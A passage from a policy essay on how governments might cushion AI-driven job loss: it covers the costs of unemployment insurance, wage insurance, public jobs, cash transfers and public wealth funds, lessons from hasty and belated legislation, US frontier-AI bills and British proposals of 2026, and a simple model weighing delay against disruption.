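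Justino and Martorano's *Welfare Spending and Political Conflict in Latin America, 1970-2010* found that welfare spending was also associated with less conflict in 12 countries. The effect was larger where inequality fell and trust in institutions rose. How governments hand out the money may matter too. Del Tredici's *Buying stones* compared protests in Argentina with 364 national programs between 2008 and 2019, and found that spending under fixed rules was related to protest differently from spending at officials' discretion. If officials can choose who gets help, people may have an incentive to block roads to get it, which fixed rules would remove.

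Evidence from the United States in the 1930s concerns crime rather than unrest. In *Striking at the Roots of Crime*, Fishback, Johnson and Kantor (2010) studied 81 large cities from 1930 to 1940 and found that 10 percent more relief spending reduced property crime by about 1.5 percent. An earlier draft by Johnson, Kantor and Fishback estimated a fall in crime of 5.6 to 10 percent, so the result depends heavily on the method. Theft is a sign of hardship, but it can fall while strikes increase, as happened in many American cities later in the decade.

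Relief therefore seems to prevent some unrest when the grievance is hunger or a sudden loss of income and the state can deliver what it promises. None of these studies covers office workers in a rich democracy who lose their jobs to AI.

### What replacing lost pay would cost

Suppose wages make up 60 percent of GDP, 10 percent of workers lose jobs that paid the average wage, and the government replaces 60 percent of their lost pay. This would cost 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 3.6 percent of GDP a year. For comparison, American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and most of that spending was temporary.

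The actual budget gap is larger because people who lose their wages also stop paying tax on them. Suppose the average tax rate is 30 percent on wages and 20 percent on income from capital, such as profits and rents, and that total output does not change, so the 6 percent of GDP that employers save on wages goes to owners of capital. The government then loses 1.8 percent of GDP in wage taxes and gains 1.2 percent in capital taxes. Its shortfall is 3.6 + 1.8 − 1.2 = 4.2 percent of GDP.

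| Share of workers displaced | Payments (% of GDP) | Shortfall (% of GDP) | Wage tax rate that closes it (now 30%) | Capital tax rate that closes it (now 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 31% | 22% |
| 5% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 34% | 25% |
| 10% | 3.6 | 4.2 | 38% | 29% |
| 20% | 7.2 | 8.4 | 48% | 36% |
| 30% | 10.8 | 12.6 | 60% | 42% |

The last two columns are alternatives. If the government relies on wage taxes, fewer workers pay for more people without work as displacement grows, and at 30 percent displacement the tax rate has to double. Higher wage taxes also give employers another reason to replace their remaining workers. Taxes on capital are easier to raise in theory, because capital income grows as wages shrink.

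Capital can move abroad, and some will be there from the start. If a Canadian insurance company replaces its claims staff with an American AI model, Canada pays the benefits while much of the profit may arise in California. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), suggest relying more on consumption taxes as labor income shrinks, and later on taxes on AI capital if AI systems come to use much of the economy's output themselves. Governments can tax foreign companies' sales more easily than their profits, but consumption taxes also fall on people who live on benefits.

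Economic growth would help. If 10 percent of workers were displaced and owners received all the gains from growth, GDP would have to rise by 21 percent for the existing 20 percent capital tax to close the shortfall. AI might eventually bring that much growth, but the government would have to pay benefits as soon as people lost their pay. Those benefits would cost less if most of the people affected were young and earned less than average, as in the American payroll data, or if they soon found other jobs.

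### Comparing the instruments

Governments can support people who lose work in at least six ways. The costs below are rough illustrations that assume 10 percent of workers are displaced.

| Instrument | Speed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Weeks, if a system exists | 3.6% of GDP a year | Payments run out, and people who were never hired get nothing |
| Wage insurance | Months | 0.6% a year | No help for people who find no new job |
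| Retraining | One to three years before earnings rise | 0.5% once, plus income support | Courses prepare people for jobs that are also disappearing |
| Public jobs | Months to years | 4.5% a year | Useless projects, and private firms struggle to hire |
| Cash for all | Weeks, with a good register of residents | 10% a year | Far too little to replace a salary |
| Shares in AI profits | Years to decades | About 20% once, to buy a tenth of listed companies | Small payments when people first need them |

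The wage insurance figure assumes that everyone finds a job at 80 percent of their old pay and the government covers half the difference. The retraining figure assumes that 16 million Americans each take a $10,000 course. The public jobs figure assumes pay at 60 percent of the average wage, plus a quarter more for materials and supervisors. Cash for all means $1,000 a month for every American adult.

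Unemployment insurance is the easiest form of support to expand. In March 2020, the US Congress added $600 a week to existing benefits, and Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that the typical eligible worker could receive 145 percent of their lost pay. Benefits were this high because old state computer systems could not easily calculate a share of each person's wage, and some people still waited months for the money. Unemployment insurance suits a recession, when most people expect to return to similar work. It is less suited to AI displacement if the old occupation is not coming back, and it would not cover the graduates whom employers in the United States and France have stopped hiring.

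Wage insurance tops up people's pay only after they take a new job, so it encourages them to accept one quickly. The best evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American program for workers who lost jobs because of imports, which offered wage insurance to those aged 50 or over. In a 2024 study, Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the extra taxes they paid covered the program's cost. This is strong evidence that wage insurance works when jobs are available. If AI took over many occupations at once, there might be few new jobs for people to take.

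Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) mainly offered retraining, with mixed results. A 2012 evaluation for the US Department of Labor found that four years after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 a year less than similar people who didn't take part. A 2018 study by Hyman found better results by comparing workers whose applications were assigned, largely by chance, to lenient or strict investigators. Workers with approved applications earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the yearly gain faded by the end. Hyman's method is more convincing because people who choose to enroll may already have worse prospects than those who don't.

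A bigger problem was that TAA reached so few people. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that in places hit by Chinese imports, spending on disability benefits rose more than thirty times as much as spending on TAA. Workers had to show that trade had contributed to their layoffs. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder, given that economists with millions of payroll records still disagree about AI's effect on jobs. A program for AI displacement would probably work better if it helped anyone who lost their income, whatever the cause. Congress let TAA's authority lapse in 2022, and the Department of Labor stopped accepting new groups of workers.

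Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) may have softened the political reaction to trade. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), Yotam Margalit found that trade-related layoffs reduced President George W. Bush's 2004 vote less in areas where the government had approved more of the affected workers for help. Those areas may also have had better-organized unions or more capable officials, so the aid may explain only part of the difference.

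Public jobs can start quickly when a government is desperate. In the United States, the federal share of relief spending rose from 2 percent in 1932 to almost 79 percent in 1934, and much of it paid for work. Neumann, Fishback and Kantor (2010) describe how officials tried to protect private employers by paying well below private hourly wages and choosing projects that governments had traditionally built. Employers still complained that they could not find workers. In *The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market*, Neumann, Fishback and Kantor (2007) found some support for this complaint, since increases in work relief led to lower private employment and higher private earnings. This is a drawback during a recovery, but it would matter less if private firms had permanently stopped needing these workers. *How Successful Was the New Deal?*, a review of research on the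 period, reports that each dollar spent on relief and public works raised a state's income by about a dollar.

Giving everyone cash avoids having to decide who deserves help, and it reaches graduates who have never had a job. But most of the money goes to people who have lost nothing, and $1,000 a month is far less than a programmer's salary. In a large American experiment, the non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people with low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that those who received the larger sum worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. David Broockman and colleagues found that the money had little effect on their political views or participation. However, these were people with steady low incomes, and someone who had just lost a career might respond differently.

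Shares in AI profits would give people an income that grows as capital replaces labor. Alaska's oil-funded Permanent Fund has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. If corporate profits are 12 percent of GDP, a national fund that owned a tenth of all companies would earn at most 1.2 percent of GDP, or about $1,400 a year for each American adult. That would help, but it could not replace a wage. Alaska's dividend is also hard to change. Its size has been one of the most bitter issues in state politics since the governor halved it in 2016.

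A government worried about the next two or three years would gain most from unemployment insurance that lasts longer and covers people entering the workforce, and from wage insurance for those who move to lower-paid jobs. A public fund takes a long time to grow, so it should start early if it is to make a difference later.

### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

Governments have mostly offered training. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for rapid retraining of workers displaced by AI, with existing agency funds. In January 2026, the British government set a goal of training 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. Training is cheap and popular, and ministers can offer it without saying that jobs will disappear, but it depends on there being other jobs to train for.

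AI companies have suggested more ambitious measures. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that governments redistribute perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue, while acknowledging that this went against his economic interest. The tax would raise far too little for a large shock. Covering a bill of 3.6 percent of GDP would require AI revenue equal to 120 percent of GDP. In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of ideas for different degrees of disruption, from training grants to a version of TAA for AI and a national fund with stakes in AI companies. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) also proposed a public wealth fund, as well as benefits that expand automatically when displacement passes a threshold and heavier reliance on capital taxes.

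These companies have a financial interest in how governments support people who lose work. Compensation allows them to keep selling products that replace workers while taxpayers bear much of the cost, and it may weaken demands to slow adoption. Anthropic's list included faster permits for AI infrastructure, which would help its business. A public fund that owned AI shares would give citizens part of the profits, but it would also give the government a financial reason to protect those companies from regulation and competition. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, and a wealth fund may well be a good idea, but governments should ask the companies how much they would pay.

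Politicians and unions closer to the affected workers tend to ask for more control over how employers use AI. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 32-hour week and a tax on companies that replace workers. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, began a campaign that month for stronger bargaining rights over AI. These proposals would protect people who already have jobs, including union members, better than people looking for their first one. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large employers report layoffs caused by AI. The reports would give the government better information but would not compensate workers.

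Economists agree more on the need to act soon than on which policies to use. In a July 2026 statement, leading economists, including the co-directors of MIT's Stone Center, called for institutions that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans", which suggests preventing job losses as much as compensating workers for them. Some economists advise AI companies or receive research money from them, which is relevant when assessing their proposals.

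### What money cannot replace

A job gives people status, a routine and colleagues as well as pay, and a benefit may replace only the pay. The best evidence comes from an experiment in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, where Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) gave some people paid work and others the same amount of cash without work. Work improved people's psychological well-being, but cash alone did not. Two-thirds of those with work were willing to continue without pay, so income was probably not all they wanted. The difference between work and cash may be smaller elsewhere, because people in refugee camps have unusually little to do.

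Governments can offer public jobs to people who lose work. In 2020 the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl began offering a job to everyone who had been out of work for a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had more financial security and felt more valued and more involved in the community. The town includes Marienthal, where researchers studied the closure of a textile factory in the early 1930s. The unemployed people of Marienthal became resigned rather than rebellious, so a government that looked only at public order would have missed the harm to them. They borrowed fewer library books although they had more time to read, and many dropped out of politics.

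Payments also miss people who still have work. Kurer found that right-wing populists gained most from employed people whose standing was falling, which suggests that even a perfect benefit for the unemployed would leave much of the political reaction unaddressed. Income support also can't resolve grievances that aren't about income. In the summer of 2020, the police killing of George Floyd led to some of the largest protests in US history, even though unemployment benefits replaced more than the typical worker's lost pay. Most of the protests were peaceful, but some turned into riots.

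Defenders of compensation can reply that it can be useful even if it doesn't satisfy people. Past riots often came when displaced workers also faced hunger or debt, both of which money prevents. Money also gives people time to look for better work, organize or vote, so they don't have to act in desperation.

Bargaining power is harder to replace than income. Workers can strike, but people who live on benefits have nothing to withhold, and their political influence may fall if the economy no longer needs their labor. A legal right to support helps only as long as the people who receive it can defend it. English laborers had such a right for more than two centuries, but in 1834, when hardly any of them could vote, Parliament replaced the system with a much harsher one.

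## Keeping laws and institutions up to date

Wage insurance, benefits for new graduates and a public fund all need legislation, and legislators can fail by passing a bad law too quickly or a good one too late. Bostrom and colleagues named both errors without giving examples, but there are clear cases of both from the last few decades.

### A law passed in weeks and a law passed twelve years late

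On May 18, 1991, a pit bull terrier badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford, England. The government promised a new law within days. The House of Commons took the bill through all its stages in one day, June 10, and the Dangerous Dogs Act became law on July 25. It banned four types of dog, including pit bulls, which British breeders had never officially defined. Owners had to prove that a suspected dog was not a pit bull, and courts had to order the death of any unregistered one, even if it had never bitten anybody. After years of litigation, Parliament gave judges discretion over these orders in 1997. John Tulloch and colleagues found in 2021 that hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 15.0 in 2018. Other things changed in those years, including how many people kept dogs, so the rise does not prove that the ban did nothing, but there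 is little sign that it made people safer.

The United States made the opposite error in finance. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether her agency should regulate derivatives that banks traded privately. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults.) The Treasury and the Federal Reserve objected at once. That September a hedge fund with huge derivative positions, Long-Term Capital Management, nearly collapsed, and banks had to rescue it. In October Congress temporarily barred Born's agency from making new rules, and in December 2000 it exempted most of the market from regulation.

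The worldwide face value of these contracts then grew from $95 trillion to $673 trillion by June 2008. In September 2008 the insurer AIG could not meet its obligations on derivatives tied to mortgages, and the government lent it $85 billion to prevent its collapse. Congress regulated the market in July 2010, twelve years after Born's proposal. Bad mortgages would have caused a serious crisis anyway, but earlier rules could have forced AIG to set aside money to cover its obligations.

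A legislator can judge whether acting too soon or too late is the greater risk by comparing the harm that another few months would bring with what could be learned in that time. Serious dog attacks were rare and were not increasing, while a few weeks of hearings would have revealed that police could not reliably identify a pit bull. The derivatives market, by contrast, was growing by about 30 percent a year, and every new contract gave another firm a reason to oppose rules. The near-collapse in 1998 was also a warning from inside the market. Born's opponents argued that doubts about the legality of existing contracts could cause a panic, but that was a reason to exempt those contracts from new rules, not to leave new ones unregulated.

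### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change because firms have invested in it and people have arranged their lives around it.

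The European Union's AI Act illustrates the risk of regulating early. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, and wrote it mainly for systems with a specific use, such as screening job applicants. When general-purpose chatbots arrived, the EU "scrambled to modify" its draft, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The EU later postponed much of the Act. Liu notes that, after amendments in 2026, the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

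The dilemma describes only a tendency, because some technologies stay easy to change even when they are widely used. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. The industry was already large, yet governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, partly because manufacturers could develop substitutes. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily, rather than wait or guess.

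Following that advice requires knowing how slow a government is. Liu proposes measuring three delays: how long a technology's effects take to become visible, how long institutions then take to respond, and how long help takes to reach the people affected. Liu counts an action as a response only if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, or delivers money or other support, which excludes speeches and preliminary consultations.

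### Whether expiry dates lead to real review

Legislators usually vote to keep laws that are due to expire, so an expiry date may not remove a mistaken law, although it seems to follow Collingridge's advice exactly. In November 1974 the British Parliament passed temporary anti-terrorism powers eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs. It renewed or re-enacted them for a quarter of a century and then replaced them with a permanent law.

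The USA PATRIOT Act became law in October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Congress set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and later renewed the others several times with little change. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of these powers to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. When that power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry dates had forced a vote each time, but most legislators could not review the program properly until they knew it existed.

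Expiry dates sometimes do lead to real review. In February 2007 the Canadian House of Commons voted 159 to 124 to let two anti-terrorism powers lapse. The opposition could block renewal because the government had no majority. Parliament restored the powers in 2013. In Texas a permanent commission with its own staff studies each state agency before its expiry date, and the legislature has abolished about 40 agencies outright since 1977. Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that 36 states had passed such laws, but that about a third had already repealed or suspended them.

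Useful laws can also lapse for unrelated reasons. A 2015 American law lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust rules. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it only for a short period. Roll Call (2026) reports that objections to a federal cybersecurity agency helped hold up a long-term renewal.

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, but they suggest that an expiry date leads to review when somebody has new information and either the staff to study it or the votes to act on it. Otherwise, legislators tend to renew the law without reviewing it.

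It also matters what happens if lawmakers do nothing. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, after which the states would have regained their powers unless Congress acted. The Senate had rejected a blunter version in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

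### Other tools and how they fail

Legislators can set a goal and let an agency write the details, which the agency can change faster than a legislature can amend a law. In 2023, British ministers used such a power to add the XL bully to the types of dog banned by law, within four months of announcing the ban. Delegation fails when the agency has too few staff or too narrow a mandate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, has a budget of $15 million a year. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a proposal to raise this to $100 million and let the center pay experts more than normal government salaries. Without such an increase, a requirement to submit models for testing could achieve little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement is effective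 only to the extent that the center can keep pace with releases.

Rules that take effect automatically under set conditions avoid the need for a new vote, but they work only if lawmakers choose the right measurement years ahead. Since 1970 the United States has had a program that extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is both high and well above its level in earlier years. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that the earlier years used for comparison were also bad. States risked losing the extra benefits while jobs were still scarce, and Congress had to let them compare current unemployment with that of an earlier year. A rule for AI displacement that relied on unemployment claims could fail even sooner, because it would miss graduates who can't find work.

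Trial periods work best when results appear quickly and the government can undo the measure. For seven months in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city. Traffic fell by about a fifth, public opposition softened, and residents narrowly approved the charge in a referendum. A trial is much less informative for a rule meant to prevent rare disasters, because seven months will probably pass without one whether or not the rule works.

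A mandatory review costs little, but an agency can meet the requirement by publishing a statement that nothing needs to change. It is harder to pretend to have reserve staff, though they are tempting to cut in a quiet year. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the federal disaster agency was about 35 percent short of its staffing target. Reserve AI specialists would be harder to keep, since they could earn far more at the companies they would be checking.

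### Reform under pressure in 1832

All these tools work only if the legislature can act. Sometimes its members benefit from the arrangement that needs changing, as they did in Britain before the Reform Act of 1832. At most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Landowners picked the members for some constituencies that had only a handful of voters, while Manchester and Birmingham had no seats. The act moved seats to the industrial cities and gave the vote to more property owners, roughly doubling the electorate.

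In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites share power to prevent revolution. Their theory rests on a commitment problem. Suppose the poor would gain 30 over five years by revolting, but can organize a revolt in only one of those years. A frightened elite can offer them 10 a year, but everyone knows it will stop paying once the danger passes, so the offer is worth only 10. The vote is harder to take back. If it lets the poor obtain 10 every year, it is worth 50, and they have no reason to revolt. The theory also implies that if the poor could threaten revolt every year, the elite could calm them without giving up power, because it would have to keep paying.

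*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tested part of this theory with the Swing Riots. Most of the riots fell between the elections of 1830 and 1831, and the 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 riots took place within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies, an average of 9.5 each. They compared these counts with the share of seats won by the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform. That share rose from 43 percent in 1830 to 57 percent in 1831, and it rose more in constituencies with more riots nearby. The comparison allowed for each constituency's earlier support for the Whigs and for differences such as population and the power of local patrons.

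In the simple comparison, nearby riots account for about half of the 14-point rise, or roughly 0.7 points per riot. But reform might have been gaining support anyway in the places where laborers were angry. Aidt and Franck therefore used the travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where they date the first disturbances to August 3, 1830. The riots spread along the roads, so places closer to Sevenoaks had more of them for reasons that presumably had little to do with local politics. This and a second method gave effects two to five times as large. The upper end is hard to believe, because it implies that the reformers would have lost many seats without the riots. Distance from Kent also roughly tracks distance from London, with its newspapers and news of revolution in France, although Aidt and Franck adjusted for links to the capital. More reassuringly, the riots do not predict the result of the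 1830 election, which came before most of them. Nearby violence probably made voters more willing to accept reform, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

But the rioters did not get the vote, which fits the simple version of the theory badly. The act mainly enfranchised the urban middle class. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters may have hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the rural and urban poor. If so, the act appeased the rioters' possible allies rather than the rioters.

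There are several rival explanations:

- Public opinion. Constituencies sent about six times as many petitions for reform as against it.
- Party advantage. Whig leaders had wanted limited reform long before the riots, partly because they expected the new voters to support them.
- Modernization. Industry and a growing middle class made the old system untenable. Aidt and Franck, in *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, found only limited support for this.
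- Better government. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that part of the elite wanted a wider electorate so that politicians would spend on public services such as clean water instead of favors.

Reformers won the House of Commons vote of March 1831 by 302 to 301. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) found that peaceful agitation and mass support influenced the vote a good deal, party advantage and violence in towns had some influence, and violence in the countryside had none. With a majority of one, any of these influences could have been decisive. Evidence from other countries more clearly supports the theory that the threat of revolution spurs democratic reform. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* (Aidt, Leon and colleagues) reports that credible threats also led to reform elsewhere in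 nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

The reformers already knew what they wanted when the crisis came. In February 1830, six months before the riots, the Commons had voted down a proposal to give seats to Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds. The unrest changed people's votes much more than it changed the proposals. In 1991, by contrast, ministers started drafting after the attack. A legislature that prepares bills in calm periods can act quickly in a crisis without improvising. It also needs a way to hear from people it excludes, a point close to Huntington's about institutions that cannot absorb new groups.

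### The American bills of December 2026

In early December 2026, members of the US Congress were considering three bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

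The FRONTIER Act, as Representative Lori Trahan revised it, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organizations to do the checking. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

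Anthropic released new versions of its largest Claude model in May, August and November 2025. Releases have not slowed since then. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The table uses a cautious rate of one major release every three months from a single company.

| Step | Delay | Major releases in that time |
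|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act: emergency halting orders | Almost none | 0 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: federal rules | 180 days | 2 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: developers' duties | 1 year | 4 |
| SAFE AI Act: most measures | 18 months | 6 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: longest scheduled wait for a new threshold | 2.5 years | 10 |
| EU AI Act: proposal to first high-risk rules | 6 years 8 months | 27 |

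The delays in the American bills begin only when a bill becomes law, which may take some time. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, so sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills. If the SAFE AI Act became law in July 2027, most of its measures would begin in January 2029.

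Yet 18 months is fast for a regulator. In 2009 the GAO examined 16 federal rules and found they had taken four years on average. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gave the new regulator 180 days and still required it to publish its proposals and take public comments. An agency working to that deadline with a small staff could easily repeat the haste of 1991. It would make sense to phase in the duties. Developers could start reporting serious incidents to the federal government within weeks, since California already requires such reports, while standards that need new tests could come later.

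The July text is also easier to correct because it requires the regulator to review its rules every year and to withdraw an independent checker's license if new technology makes the checker's methods obsolete. But it contains one mistake that would be hard to correct. A model counts as frontier only if its developer used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train it, and the regulator may raise this number but not lower it. If better methods allow developers to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law will not cover those models until Congress amends it.

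Congress seems closer to delay than to haste, since its situation resembles derivatives in 1998 more than dangerous dogs in 1991. AI companies are growing quickly, each new model can do more, and several states have already tried similar rules. Schiff argues for speed by pointing to social media, which Congress left to regulate itself. But an early law can do harm if it is weak. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that passing it could forestall stronger rules, since legislators would consider the subject closed. Nobody can test that prediction in advance, but it has some precedent, since Congress passed a law it presented as modernization during the twelve years of inaction on derivatives.

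### Britain's choice to start with principles

Britain has put international principles on AI ahead of a dedicated British AI law. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants a deal in 2027, when Britain presides over the G20 group of large economies. The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

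Burnham was responding to a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which warned that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

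A good argument for starting abroad is that the leading developers are American and Chinese, so a British law could control what they sell in Britain but not what they build. A British law that differed from later international rules might also soon need amending. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot bind its members, and by Liu's test a statement of principles does not end the delay. Domestic law in Britain is already slow. The government published its plan to regulate harmful online content in April 2019, Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the first main duties took effect in March 2025. If ministers begin an AI bill only after the G20 presidency ends and the bill moves at the same speed, its first main duties will take effect in late 2033.

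The two tasks can overlap. Parliament could soon pass a short act that requires incident reports and gives the institute a legal right to test models, then add further duties once the G20 has reached an agreement. Burnham's approach is defensible only if officials draft the bill during the talks, because waiting until the talks end would be a big risk.

### Whether AI can speed up government

AI is outpacing legislators, but it might also help them keep up. Britain's government gave 20,000 officials Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months in late 2024, and in June 2025 it reported that, by their own estimates, they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade, published later that year, found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

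Results are better for narrow tasks that people can check. In 2025 a British tool called Consult sorted more than 2,000 public responses on the regulation of cosmetic procedures in Scotland, and the government said the tool identified nearly the same themes as officials did. The government estimated that such tools could save 75,000 days of work a year across all its consultations.

Drafting rules is riskier. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that a US government team was using an AI tool to find federal regulations to abolish, and that housing officials had caught it misreading the law. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini, and hoped to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days. The best models of late 2026 are much better and probably make fewer such errors. But an American court can strike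 down a rule if the agency can't justify its reasoning, so officials still have to understand the rules they sign.

Faster drafting also saves less time than one might expect. If research and drafting take 12 months of the GAO's 48-month average, and AI makes them ten times faster, the rule still takes about 37 months. Much of the remaining time goes to public comment, legal review and disagreement. Some of this delay is waste, but some of it gives a vet or a small firm time to explain why the draft won't work, so cutting all of it could let a government pass bad laws faster.

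AI may be most useful to lawmakers before a crisis. A small team could keep draft bills ready for several kinds of AI shock, use AI to check them every month against new court rulings and new AI models, and ask outside experts to look for mistakes. In a crisis, legislators would still have to decide whether to pass a bill, but they would have one that had already been reviewed.

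## How fast the transition should go

If a government cannot pass laws fast enough to keep up with AI, it could try to slow AI down. Slower change gives workers time to find other jobs and officials time to correct mistakes. It also postpones whatever AI would add to people's incomes and health, so a sensible pace has to balance the harm from disruption against the harm from delay.

### A model of delay and disruption

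A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two costs trade off. Suppose full use of AI would raise annual GDP by 20 percent, and a country phases it in evenly over *T* years. During those years it gets, on average, half of the gain, so it loses 10 percent of GDP a year compared with a country that switches overnight. In total, delay costs 0.1*T* years of GDP.

Suppose also that AI displaces 30 percent of workers over the *T* years of the transition, or 0.3/*T* of them each year. Let the yearly cost of disruption, as a share of GDP, be 10 times the square of the share of workers displaced that year. If 10 percent of workers are displaced in one year, the cost is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, or 10 percent of GDP. If 5 percent are, the cost is 2.5 percent. The yearly cost is therefore 10 × (0.3/*T*)² = 0.9/*T*², and the total over *T* years is 0.9/*T*.

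The total harm from a transition lasting *T* years is 0.1*T* + 0.9/*T*, where the first term is the harm from delay and the second is the harm from disruption. A longer transition is better as long as the extra time reduces the harm from disruption by more than it increases the harm from delay. The two changes are equal when 0.1 = 0.9/*T*², so the best length is three years. If disruption is four times as harmful, the condition becomes 0.1 = 3.6/*T*², and the best length is six years.

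| Years to full use | Delay (years of GDP) | Disruption (years of GDP) | Total | Total if disruption costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 2.05 | 2.18 |

The best pace is not very sensitive to mistakes about the harm from disruption, because it depends on the square root of that harm. A government that underestimates the harm by half will choose a transition about 30 percent too short.

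The best transition length, *T*, is much more sensitive to how the cost rises with speed. Suppose the yearly cost, as a share of GDP, equals the share of workers displaced that year. Displacing 10 percent in a year still costs 10 percent of GDP, but displacing 3 percent a year for ten years costs 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 years of GDP, the same as displacing all 30 percent in one year. Spreading the change out then saves nothing, and the best *T* is as short as possible. In this model, slowing down makes sense only if each lost job does more harm when many people lose their jobs at once.

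The model also leaves out that developers could use extra time to make AI safer, and that some events, such as a war or a permanent loss of control over AI, can't be reversed. In the starting case, taking six years instead of three costs an extra 0.15 years of GDP. If a regime crisis with mass protest costs 0.56 years of GDP, as estimated earlier, the slower pace would have to lower its probability by about 27 percentage points to be worth it. For a catastrophe as bad as losing 50 years of GDP, a reduction of 0.3 percentage points would be enough. Even a small chance of such a catastrophe can therefore matter more than everything in the table.

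A slower pace could also have a drawback that the model does not include. If Jedlička is right that people react to the expectation of advanced AI, a longer transition could mean more years of conflict over what is coming.

### Whether faster job loss does more harm per worker

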